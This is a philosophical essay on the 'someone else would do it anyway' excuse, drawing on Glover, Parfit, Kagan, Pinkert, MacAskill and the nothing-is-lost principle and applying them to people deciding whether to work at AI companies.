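Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 English paper, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer, since somebody else is always willing to do that work. Most people wouldn't take the excuse seriously from a killer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences.

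Glover separates this excuse from the claim that an act makes only a small difference. Sometimes the difference seems small only in comparison with the whole problem. Saving one person from a famine hardly reduces the famine, but it matters enormously to that person. In other cases the effect on each victim really is tiny. A man who leaves his heater on during a power shortage may prolong a blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice.

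To show that such effects still count, Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime and each take one villager's bowl of beans. A week later they want to do it again but have moral qualms. One of them points out that each bowl holds a hundred beans, so each bandit can take a single bean from every bowl. Each bandit still goes home full, and because no villager can tell the difference one bean makes, he believes he has harmed nobody. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes to it is responsible for a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

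The bandits have miscalculated the harm each of them does. If one of them had stayed at home, the villagers would have kept a hundred more beans between them. But the weapons scientist can accept the principle of divisibility and keep his excuse, because someone else would do his share of the harm if he refused, just as if an extra bandit were waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home.

Glover doesn't think it helps to answer this excuse, as people often do, by asking "What if everyone did that?" A scientist who takes a weapons job can describe what he is doing as taking a job that an equally able person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, there would be no more weapons than before. We could insist that he ignore what other people will do, but a country that ignored its rivals' reactions might disarm alone and be destroyed.

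Glover's argument from side effects is more successful. The scientist could do something useful instead, and his colleagues may think better of weapons research if he takes the job. If he refuses on principle, he slightly discredits the research, whereas a candidate who loses the job to him will probably just complain about the shortage of posts. Refusing also lets him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and worked as slowly as he could without getting sacked, he would have to lie every day, and Glover doubts that people can easily confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

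Some side effects also reinforce themselves. Each vote for a small party makes it look more likely to win, which attracts more votes. Glover calls this a spiral. Refusals can spread in the same way, and so can the belief that nobody ever refuses.

But side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of finding other work. His refusal might change nobody's mind and leave his children poor. Glover accepts that the consequences could then favour taking the job, and if they do, a consequentialist would say he should take it. On this view the no-difference argument can succeed, but only after someone has counted everything a refusal would change, which few people who use the argument seem to have done.

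### Refusing to be the one who does it

Many people feel that Glover's scientist would be doing something wrong even if the overall consequences favoured his choice. Bernard Williams tried to explain why in 1973 with the story of a chemist called George, which MacAskill retells in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). A factory offers George a job making chemical weapons, which he deeply opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it far more zealously. Judged by the consequences for the world, he should take it. Williams argued that George's moral commitments still give him a strong reason to refuse, because he would lose his integrity by spending his working life on something he believes is wrong.

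Glover replies that George would be keeping his hands clean while leaving other people worse off. He compares this attitude to that of an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who is in a lake of fire after a wicked life. Her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

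Williams thought that integrity can sometimes be outweighed. In another of his stories, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot the captive, and objected only to the idea that the answer was obvious.

In both stories, refusing makes things worse for other people. Someone who makes the "might as well" argument says that the harm will be the same whatever he does, so by his own account he would give up only the benefit by refusing. A reason that is too weak to justify letting nineteen people die could easily be strong enough to justify turning down a salary.

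Integrity can't be the whole explanation, though, because it gives a reason only to people with the relevant commitments. MacAskill notes that many young people choosing a career have no deep commitment against working in the oil industry, for example. A chemist who had never cared about chemical weapons would lose no integrity by making them, but his indifference would not make it all right. The integrity objection works best against someone who sincerely makes the "might as well" argument, since he already agrees that the outcome is bad.

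Fairness might be another reason to refuse. Glover agrees that it is unfair to stop helping to push a car uphill, because the others then have to push harder, but he thinks that a person who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, replies that someone who cares about fairness thinks unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody. If three chemists turn down the weapons job on principle and a fourth takes it, he profits from their sacrifice even though he puts no burden on them.

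### Harm that people do together

George would fill a single post, but it usually takes many people to collapse a fish stock or run a dangerous industry. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer just as much, but none of these "Harmless Torturers" makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

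Parfit thinks that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before, and he gives two possible explanations. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer does a tiny harm to a thousand people, which adds up to the harm he used to do to one person. Glover reasoned the same way about the beans. But some people deny that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, so Parfit also proposes a principle about groups. Roughly, if the members of a group will together make people suffer, and each member knows this and expects enough of the others to go ahead, each acts wrongly by joining in.

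Parfit believes in unnoticeable harms, but he prefers to rely on the principle about groups because it is less controversial. He imagines a morning when only one torturer turns up. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and the torturer presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree, and they can still condemn the thousand torturers for what they do together.

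The choice between the explanations matters when a torturer is replaceable. If volunteers are queuing outside the torture chamber, a torturer who leaves does not reduce the victims' suffering, because the next volunteer takes his place. If an act is wrong only because of the suffering it adds, the torturer who stays has an excuse. But his act can still be wrong under a principle about groups, because he is one of the thousand people torturing the victims.

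Such a principle has to cover groups that are larger than they need to be. Parfit considers a case of helping, in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men. Once the cart is full, a latecomer has no moral reason to add his pint, because it would only make another pint overflow. Parfit states this rule only for benefits. If it also applied to harm, nobody would have a moral reason to stay out of a lynch mob that was already big enough, a conclusion few people would accept.

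### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that consequentialists need a principle about groups. Even if a group ought to act differently, he says, it isn't clear what the group's duty requires of any one member. He argues that people who think they make no difference are usually ignoring a small chance of making a large one.

He uses the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken, and assumes that the chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher doesn't order a new chicken each time he sells one. Suppose he orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases then make no difference. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens, and

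1/25 × 25 = 1

The expected harm is therefore one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken as he sold it. The size of the crate makes no difference, because a larger crate lowers the chance of triggering an order in the same proportion as it raises the number of chickens ordered.

Strictly speaking, whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on their place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. If 75 people buy chickens, any one of them could have prevented the third crate by staying at home. A customer who has no idea what the total will be still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

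Kagan thinks overfishing works in a similar way. Catching one more fish usually does no harm, but at some unknown point it leaves too few for the stock to recover. If so, a fisher can say only that their catch probably makes no difference, and the break-even rule still applies.

The arithmetic depends on what the agent knows. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. Anyone who knows these figures knows that a single customer has practically no chance of causing the larger print run, although by Kagan's method each customer should have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one shirt on average.

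The reverse is also possible. Suppose the other customers were equally likely to buy any number of shirts from 17,901 to 18,100. One more purchase would then have a 1 in 200 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or 25 on average. A fishing crew that calls the stock lost is in effect claiming to be nowhere near the point where one crew matters. Richard's customers could make the same claim about their purchases. The crew would need some evidence of how far away that point is, because near it one crew's restraint can be expected to do much more good than average.

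Budolfson notes an awkward implication for consequentialists. If chicken farmers bred and wasted so many extra birds that no single purchase could affect the number, their customers would have an excuse. Customers would therefore become more innocent as farmers behaved worse. Similarly, a developer's excuse gets stronger with each reckless rival that enters the race.

Julia Nefsky, who calls this difficulty the "Problem of Collective Harm", is also sceptical about relying on expected harm. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she says the relevant cases involve either an extremely small chance of making a difference, as in voting, or a chance of making only a tiny difference. For the first kind, she draws on Budolfson's point about slack in the supply chain.

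Nefsky and Kagan also disagree about the Harmless Torturers, a case that Kagan denies is possible. If someone asked a victim after each switch whether he was in pain, he would say no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer would have to change at some particular switch. Nefsky has argued that a harm can build up without any such sharp trigger. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), an earlier post on the same blog, takes Kagan's side and argues that people always misdescribe such cases. In its view, either many of the acts each do a very small harm or a few of them trigger a large one, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

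Suppose a customer somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, so that his own purchase would bring the total to 67 and change nothing. Kagan concedes that a consequentialist couldn't object to this purchase, at least if it didn't encourage anyone else. He regards such cases as rare.

### Being willing to stop if the others would

Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, thinks people often know they make no difference. His example is a rich warlord who buys weapons for child soldiers. The number he buys depends on his strategy and how many child soldiers he has, and hardly on the price. A supplier who refuses to sell to him can be sure another will fill the order.

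In Pinkert's main example, Ann and Ben own factories on opposite sides of a river. Waste from either factory alone would kill all the fish, which support 100 people downstream. Each factory employs 100 people. If only one owner produces cleanly, that owner's factory can't compete and closes. If both produce cleanly, both stay in business. The table shows how many of the 300 people keep their livelihoods.

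| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann produces cleanly | 300 | 100 |
| Ann pollutes | 100 | 200 |

Suppose each owner would pollute whatever the other did, and both know it. If Ann switched to clean production, 100 people would lose their jobs and the fish would still die. Under consequentialism, Ann should therefore pollute, and so should Ben. Each acts rightly, yet together they ruin the fishing community when they could have saved everyone.

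Pinkert thinks there must be something morally wrong with at least one of them. He rejects rules that would require Ann to do her part whatever Ben does, because she would be sacrificing 100 jobs for nothing. Instead, he adds a second requirement to consequentialism. A person must do what is best given how others are acting, and must also be someone who would do what was best if others acted differently. Ben fails the second requirement because he would still pollute if Ann produced cleanly, and 200 livelihoods would be lost. That is a defect in his character, even though his polluting makes nothing worse today. Ann is not at fault if she would produce cleanly as long as Ben did.

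He proves that whenever a group misses the best outcome open to it and everyone knows all the relevant facts, somebody fails this test. In a group of two, Ann and Ben, at least one of them, say Ann, could have done her part in achieving the best outcome but didn't. If doing her part would have improved matters, she acted wrongly. If it wouldn't have, that can only be because Ben wouldn't have done his, so he lacks the right disposition.

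Suppose ten crews are stripping a fish stock, and each does so because the other nine do. The stock will recover only if all ten stop, so a crew that stops alone will go bankrupt without saving it. Glover would let each crew continue, unless the side effects of stopping were important enough. Under Parfit's principle about groups, all ten seem to be acting wrongly. Pinkert would ask what each crew would do if the other nine stopped. A crew that would keep fishing anyway can't honestly use the others as its excuse.

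If the crews decide one after another and know each other's dispositions, they can't all pass the test and still strip the stock. The tenth crew would stop if it saw the other nine boats in the harbour. The ninth knows this, so it would stop if it saw the first eight there, and so on back to the first. The same kind of reasoning destroys cooperation in a game with a known last round, but here it leads the crews to stop fishing.

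The question is harder when the crews all decide at once, or can't see what the others are doing. All ten might be willing to stop, yet each might have good reason to expect the others to go on. Pinkert accepts that his proof doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that people would know if the others changed their minds. Two AI labs are in this position when each has promised to stop if the other does, but neither can check on the other. They can show that they mean it, without giving up much, by helping to make checking possible. A lab that says it would stop if others did, but opposes inspections, gives people a reason to doubt it.

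Another blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), defends ordinary consequentialism. It argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm, "delusional attempts" to cooperate are pointless and the bad actors are at fault. That seems right about Ann if she is willing to stop and Ben isn't. But in a race, each developer is also the "someone else" in his rivals' excuses, so they can't all be innocent on the grounds that the others are guilty.

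### Replacing someone at work

People who say that someone else would do the job usually assume that the replacement would do it equally well. MacAskill, who writes about choosing a career to do good, does not assume this. Suppose a doctor, Sophie, could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, a slightly less able doctor might take it and save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would then save one extra life a week.

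MacAskill applies the same reasoning to controversial careers, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If Sophie turned down a job there, someone else would take it, and the company would probably emit as much carbon dioxide as before. Sophie might even reduce its emissions, because she cares about the climate. She also plans to give much of her salary to charity. Her taking the job would benefit some people and harm nobody, so MacAskill concludes that it can be ethically better than taking a harmless job with much lower pay.

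MacAskill recognises that replacing one person with another can change who is harmed. A financial trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from the person who would otherwise have had her job, so she may harm people who would have been safe. He thinks this can still be justified if she doesn't intend the harm and either reduces the total harm or does far more good with her donations.

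This reasoning does little to excuse someone who keeps the money. MacAskill's argument is about people who join a company to fund good causes, whom he distinguishes from those who join for selfish reasons. One of his examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill also excludes careers such as contract killing, and he warns that idealists in high-paying jobs may burn out or gradually adopt their colleagues' values and stop giving.

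The calculation about the charity doctor can also count against taking a harmful job. Employers try to hire the best candidate, so the person who gets an offer is probably better at the work than whoever would replace him. Suppose a good engineer would bring an AI disaster forward by ten days and his replacement by nine. If he takes the job, everyone alive loses a day.

Not everyone who refuses the work is replaced. If a replacement comes from a rival AI lab, that lab now has a vacancy. Companies may also have to offer higher salaries when fewer people are willing to work for them, and then hire fewer people. If 100 engineers leave an industry and only 80 people replace them, each departure has removed a fifth of an engineer on average. Even a perfect replacement takes time to find and train, and if that takes four months, the project loses four months of work.

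So replacement usually reduces q, but not to zero. Someone who knows only that his employer could replace him doesn't know how much difference his leaving would make.

### Staying at an AI company or leaving

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make systems like ChatGPT possible, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Prakash reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023).

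Somebody else would probably have done Hinton's work eventually. But for much of his career most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, so without him it might have taken years longer, and those years could have been valuable. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he thinks superintelligence will arrive faster than he had expected and wishes he had thought about safety earlier.

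Hinton was looking back, whereas a researcher at an AI company may still be deciding whether to stay. George's story suggests one argument for staying. If careful people leave, their replacements may care more about speed and less about safety. Employees may also learn about problems that outsiders don't, and have more influence over what the company does about them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, could speak as people still doing the work.

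On the other side, a researcher who makes AI more capable may be hastening the disaster while he waits for a chance to be useful. He will work among people who believe in what they are doing, and he may come to share their view of the risks. If he criticises the industry in public, people can ask why he still takes its money. Leaving can also have more influence than staying, but mostly when the person is famous. Glover observes that it could have mattered a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell had refused to go along with everyone else, but that most people attract much less interest. Hinton's departure made news around the world, but a junior engineer's might go unnoticed outside his team.

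Much depends on what the researcher does. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, and whose replacement would be less thorough, has a good reason to stay. Worrying about larger models more than one's colleagues do is a weaker reason to stay and train them. A researcher who says that he is a restraining influence should be able to name something he has delayed, prevented or made safer that his replacement wouldn't have. Schindler could have named the output of his factories, which was lower than it would have been under another manager. A researcher who can't name anything is left with the excuse that his work makes no difference.

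Signing a statement in favour of a joint slowdown is fairly weak evidence of the disposition that Pinkert requires, because the signer gives up so little. A researcher would give better evidence by supporting a law that would cut his own company's profits, or by agreeing with colleagues to all stop work at a certain point.

### Blame for a harm that would have happened anyway

A court wouldn't acquit a getaway driver because his cousin had been ready to drive instead. The bank would have lost the same money and the robbers would have escaped just as quickly without him, but he helped them. Budolfson gives the similar example of a person who violates a victim's rights by joining in a group assault, even if the victim ends up no worse off.

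Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by taking part in it. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people are accountable for the harm they intentionally help to do together, regardless of how much difference each person makes. If he is right, the moral reading of premise 4 is false, because an act can be wrong even if it adds a benefit and no harm.

Buying a factory-farmed chicken may not make someone complicit by supporting the farm. Budolfson points out that if the purchase is too small to affect how many chickens the farm raises, it may also be too small to affect the farm's income, so it isn't clear that the customer has supported anyone. An engineer can't easily say this about his employer, because the company assigns him part of its work, he does it on purpose, and it pays him because it expects to benefit.

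A consequentialist can reply that the engineer can't be blamed if he has done nothing wrong. Littlejohn (2015), in *Potency and Permissibility*, makes this connection using a diner who orders the last lobster because someone else will if he doesn't. If the diner knows that he has no duty to refrain, nobody can hold him responsible for ordering it. The same goes for the engineer, so those who blame him have to show that he had a duty to stay out of the project, not just that the project does harm.

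Even without such a duty, there may be something wrong with the engineer himself. Glover distinguishes between judging acts and judging people. He can admire someone who refuses to do a terrible thing and still think refusing was a mistake. Equally, a man who accepts a job in a death camp may change nothing, but his willingness to do it for the wages shows something dreadful about him. Pinkert's test leads to a similar view of an arms dealer who would go on selling to the warlord even if every other dealer had stopped.

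Blame also depends on what a person knew. By December 2024, Hinton was relying on a different defence from "someone else would do it". CKPG Today reports that he felt no "guilty regret", which he defined as regretting something you knew at the time you shouldn't do, and that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. This is a much better defence for research he began decades before most people took the danger seriously. Someone who joins an AI company today to earn money before a disaster he expects can't use it.

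## Harming what is already doomed, and the duties that remain

The getaway driver with a willing cousin can say that someone else would have done the harm. People also defend a harm by saying that its victim was doomed anyway and that some good came of it. This defence relies on the nothing-is-lost principle, which philosophers have discussed mostly in relation to human embryos. The principle is probably the closest moral philosophy comes to working out the "might as well" argument.

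### Embryos that nobody will use

Fertility clinics usually create more embryos than their patients need, and freeze or discard the rest. Scientists can take stem cells from these embryos to study diseases such as Parkinson's, but doing so kills the embryo. Gene Outka, a professor of philosophy and Christian ethics at Yale, thought a human embryo has value in its own right, so nobody should create one in order to destroy it. But he would let researchers use the 100,000 or so spare embryos that American clinics already had. According to *Ethics of Human Stem Cell Research* (2002), the transcript of a meeting of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, he allowed an exception to the ban on killing the innocent if they will die anyway and other innocent life will be saved.

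Devolder, in *Killing Discarded Embryos and the Nothing-Is-Lost Principle*, states the principle more generally. It is presumptively permissible to cause a loss intentionally, even if this would normally be wrong, when

1. the loss is going to occur in any case, and
2. one can expect something good to come of causing it.

"Presumptively" leaves room for other objections, for example that the couple who conceived the embryo never agreed to the research.

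Suppose you like tropical furniture but think it wrong to fell endangered trees to make it. You then find that an endangered tree in your garden has a fatal disease, so you cut it down and make a table. Devolder thinks the principle could justify this. Your reasoning is a "might as well" argument, and there seems to be nothing wrong with it.

### Three meanings of "in any case"

The bioethicist Dan Brock pointed out that "in any case" is ambiguous. His stronger version of the principle requires that the loss will occur whatever anyone does. The tree meets this condition if nobody can cure it. The embryos don't, because a clinic could keep them frozen or give them to another couple.

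In Brock's weaker version, the loss will occur if the agent merely abstains from causing it, given what other people will in fact do. The embryos meet this condition, since the clinic will let them die if the researcher turns them down. So does an abandoned baby whom nobody else will help. If a medical researcher finds the baby and walks on, it will die, so the weaker version would permit him to use it in a lethal experiment instead. Brock thought that the researcher should obviously look after the baby, and that anyone who gives embryos significant moral status should reject the weaker version for them too.

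Devolder says the weaker version goes wrong because it considers only what happens if the researcher does nothing. She proposes a mixed version, which requires that, given what others will do, the loss would occur whatever the agent did, or at least whichever of his reasonable options he took. The researcher could save the baby, so this version doesn't let him experiment on it.

She tests the mixed version on Tim, who faces almost the same choice as Bernard Williams's Jim. He can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the other one, but here the soldiers' captain has specified that he must shoot Mika. If Tim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Turning the gun on the soldiers would only get him and all the captives killed. The captain could still spare Mika, but nothing Tim can do would save Mika. Devolder finds it somewhat plausible that Tim is permitted to shoot.

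| | Lost whatever anyone does | Lost if the agent merely abstains | Lost whatever the agent does, given the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned baby | No | Yes | No |
| Mika | No | Yes | Yes |

The first premise of the "might as well" argument is that the bad outcome will occur whatever I do (the condition in the right-hand column). People who use the argument often establish only the condition in the middle column. An engineer who says that a rival would do his work if he resigned is considering only staying or resigning quietly. He could also resign in public, give evidence to legislators or persuade his colleagues to stop with him. The marginal effect, q, has the same limitation, because it measures only what abstaining would achieve. An engineer who has shown that his q is zero may still be able to prevent the outcome in another way, just as the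 researcher who has worked out that the baby will die if he walks on may still be able to save it.

The word "reasonable" limits what can be demanded of the engineer. Devolder accepts that it may not be reasonable to expect a researcher to give a donated embryo to an infertile couple, since this would be illegal if the donors had agreed only to research. But she notes that what is reasonable depends partly on the importance of what would be lost. Nobody would excuse the researcher for leaving the baby because he was late for work. An engineer who thinks everyone may die can't easily claim that giving up his salary to prevent it is too much to ask. He can still argue that campaigning would be hopeless, but he needs separate evidence for that, even if he has shown that resigning would be hopeless.

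### Killing someone for a free meal

Devolder then changes the story so that Mika is the only captive. If Tim shoots Mika, someone in a nearby village will get a free meal at the local restaurant. If he doesn't, the soldiers will shoot Mika and nobody will get the meal. Mika will still die whatever Tim does, and the meal is a benefit, but it is much harder to believe that Tim is permitted to shoot him.

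She therefore adds a third condition: the good must be proportionate to the "agency cost". This is how morally bad the agent's relationship to the loss is, such as causing it instead of allowing it. She leaves open what makes it bad. Perhaps killing is worse than letting die, or intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it, or killing damages the killer's character. A strict consequentialist can count the damage to Tim's character, but without that damage or any other bad side effect, he would have to approve of shooting Mika for the meal.

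The gain in a "might as well" argument is usually more like the meal than like nineteen lives. But an engineer isn't shooting anyone. He doesn't intend the disaster and contributes to it only indirectly, so his agency cost is presumably lower than Tim's, though it is hard to say by how much. The condition does at least favour a manager who keeps a doomed factory open to pay the workers' wages over an owner who strips it for himself.

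Outka wanted the principle to cover spare embryos but not embryos that scientists had created for research. He said it suits circumstances that we didn't start and wish were otherwise, and in which we didn't plan from the start to kill. At the President's Council on Bioethics, the political philosopher Michael Sandel asked him to consider two women who donate eggs, one to help infertile couples and the other to support research. Clinics fertilise both sets of eggs, and some embryos from each are going to die. Sandel asked why a scientist could use the first woman's embryos but not the second's, since nothing more would be lost in either case. Outka replied that creating life in order to destroy it is a wrong kind of action, and that a scientist who invites such donations is complicit in it. His reply may show why nobody should create embryos for research, but it doesn't explain what a scientist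 who had no part in creating them should do.

Devolder doubts that any of Outka's conditions settles whether the act is permissible. Suppose Tim himself had handed the captives over to the captain, knowing what would happen. He then regrets it and does all he can to get them released, but fails. He has done something terrible, yet it could still be right for him to shoot Mika and save the other nineteen. Likewise, founders who helped start the AI race aren't automatically barred from saying that they can no longer stop it. But Tim did all he could to undo what he had done, and a founder who uses the same defence should be able to say what he has tried.

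### Helping to create the next lost cause

Tim will probably never face such a choice again, but scientists use embryos over and over. Devolder argues that each use makes people more comfortable with killing embryos and encourages clinics to produce more of them, whether the embryos used were discarded or created for research. Clinics could create fewer spare embryos, as they do in Italy, but they have less reason to change if the spares are useful. A researcher who uses embryos because they are doomed therefore contributes to the creation of more doomed embryos. Devolder concludes that the principle justifies both kinds of research or neither.

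Her argument is weaker than it looks, because she grants that if this researcher refused, someone else would use the embryo and encourage future deaths just as much. She has to rely again on the agency cost, arguing that it matters who does the encouraging. This won't convince people who already accept the excuse that someone else would do it.

The point about repetition is stronger when an agent's choices affect his later ones. If an AI company releases a model because the situation seems lost, the revenue helps pay for the next model, which may be more dangerous. The company would have to look beyond each single release to show that nothing more will be lost.

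### When death is near

If a doctor kills a patient who had a week to live, the patient loses a week. We can say nothing was lost only if we count deaths and ignore when they happen. By that standard, it would never matter when anyone died, since everyone dies eventually. Devolder mentions the common objection that you can't kill your grandmother just because she is going to die soon. Mika loses very little time because the soldiers are ready to shoot, but most doomed people have longer.

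A frozen embryo that nobody will ever implant is unusual because it has no remaining time that it could enjoy. Outka described it as having "perpetual potentiality", and he relied on this to keep the principle from extending to other cases. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender suggested several to the President's Council on Bioethics: a condemned prisoner who has lost his last appeal, a patient with days to live, a permanently unconscious person and a baby born without most of its brain. Meilaender asked why, if doctors could use an embryo because nothing could make its prospects worse, they couldn't also use the baby.

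Sandel borrowed a more extreme example from Meilaender, in which a doctor removes the organs of concentration camp prisoners to save innocent people, knowing that the Nazis have already decided to kill the prisoners. The case meets both of Outka's conditions, but Sandel thought that the Nazis' decision made the doctor no less complicit. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, another member of the council, suggested how Outka could answer the objection. A comatose adult or a dying baby is a full human being and therefore inviolable, he said, whereas an embryo has only an intermediate status. Outka accepted this. So even the principle's best-known defender thought that people keep their right not to be killed when they are comatose or dying.

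That view is hard to reconcile with letting Tim shoot. If Mika's right not to be killed is as strong as ever, it isn't obvious why saving the other nineteen should override it. One answer is that the right protects Mika's interest in staying alive, and weakens as there is less life left to protect. Harris, in *Stem Cells, Sex, and Procreation*, defends the principle that people may put any embryonic or fetal tissue to good use if it would otherwise go to waste. He thinks this is almost a platitude, and for tissue it may be, but a person can object to what others want to do with him.

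Most people would be far less troubled by the killing if Mika asked Tim to shoot so that the others could live. If Mika refused and Tim shot anyway, Tim would be taking away one of Mika's last choices. Someone who thinks that rights protect people's choices, and not just their interests, will say that a dying person's refusal counts as much as anyone else's. The same is true of less serious rights. If a council is going to demolish a house tomorrow, a passer-by who wants the copper pipes tonight should still ask the owner.

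A person who expects AI to kill everyone in ten years can't treat other people as though they were already dead. Even if he is right, they have ten years to live, and he can still ruin those years by cheating them or polluting their water. If his work also adds to the danger, he can't assume they would accept the added risk for the sake of his salary.

### "I will go on anyway"

The mixed version of the nothing-is-lost principle treats other people's choices as fixed, but not the agent's own. An agent might object that he knows he will go on exploiting the situation, so perhaps he can include this among the facts that make it lost.

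Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the standard example of this problem in 1986. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. If he accepts, he could write the review, but he would in fact keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, someone else will write a decent review. We could give the outcomes these values:

| What he does | Value |
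|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 6 |
| Accepts and never writes it | 0 |

Actualists say he should decline, because accepting would lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he could do, and laziness is no excuse. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, say the dispute is about whether an agent's obligations depend at all on what he would freely do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) has a similar case, in which you could go to an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but if you went, you would get drunk and ruin it for everyone.

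Both views have awkward implications. If Procrastinate follows only the first half of the possibilists' advice, accepting the job but not writing the review, the editor gets no review. Actualists let people escape their duties by being unreliable, since Procrastinate can turn down a job that an equally able but conscientious colleague would have to accept. Jackson and Pargetter said both that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review and that he ought not to accept, a combination many philosophers find hard to believe.

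Timmerman defends a compromise with two kinds of "ought". Morally, Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review. But there is also a practical "ought", which takes his failings into account and may require him to do something wrong now to stop himself from doing something worse later. On another view, securitism, he should accept if he could form an intention today that was firm enough to get the review written, and otherwise he should decline.

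If a man is now deciding whether to go on, neither side supports his saying "I will go on anyway, so it is lost." He is like the caretaker who predicts that the dam will burst because he has decided to go to the pub. An actualist would ask what would happen if the man stopped. If stopping would prevent the disaster, he ought to stop, even if he isn't going to.

Someone whose own wrongdoing dooms a thing has a better case for exploiting it if that wrongdoing is still in the future. Suppose a skipper can save a fish stock only by staying in harbour today and tomorrow, and he is sure that he will go out tomorrow. Staying in today would then save nothing, so an actualist might let him fish. A possibilist would say that he should stay in on both days because he can. But even for an actualist, he has other options, such as selling his boat today, which would stop him going out tomorrow and save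 the stock. Anyone who really regards his future conduct as a fixed threat has good reason to put obstacles in its way, as a gambler does when he asks a casino to ban him, so a skipper who refuses to do anything like this is simply planning to fish.

Actualism can also be a reason not to start. Suppose someone wants to found an AI lab that will stop when its models become too dangerous. Founding it and stopping would be best, not founding it would be second best, and founding it and continuing would be worst. If he knows he would give in to his investors and continue, actualists would tell him not to found the lab, just as they tell Procrastinate to decline. Possibilists would tell him to found it and then stop, but this is good advice only for people who will follow both parts.

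### Duties after a failure

Suppose the skipper does go out, and the stock is now past saving. He may feel that it no longer matters what he does, since he has failed in his main duty.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has had surprising trouble with duties that apply only after someone has broken another duty. Roderick Chisholm raised the problem in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* counts him among the first to do so. His example has four statements:

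- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

All four could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction. Let O mean "it ought to be that", g that Jones goes, and t that he tells his neighbours he is coming. Then

O(g) and O(if g, then t) imply O(t)

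not g, and (if not g, then O(not t)), imply O(not t)

Jones both ought to tell his neighbours he is coming and ought not to, which the standard system rules out. The problem arises because the system describes what would happen if everyone did as they should, in which case Jones would go and would let his neighbours know. But he is actually staying at home, and if he says he is coming, they may not look for help elsewhere.

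One family of solutions makes Jones's duties depend on time. As long as Jones can still go, he ought to go and tell them. Once it is too late, that duty has lapsed and he ought not to tell them. This seems sensible, but Jones has to be careful not to decide too soon that it is too late. If he could still catch the last bus, he ought to run for it.

James Forrester published an even starker version in 1984. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so it seems to follow that he ought to murder him gently. He can't murder Jones gently without murdering him, and in standard deontic logic, if something ought to be the case, then whatever it entails ought to be the case too. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones.

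Logicians disagree about which step to give up, but the ordinary moral view is that Smith must not kill Jones at all. If he is going to do it anyway, he still has a duty not to torture Jones. Fulfilling that lesser duty doesn't make the murder permissible.

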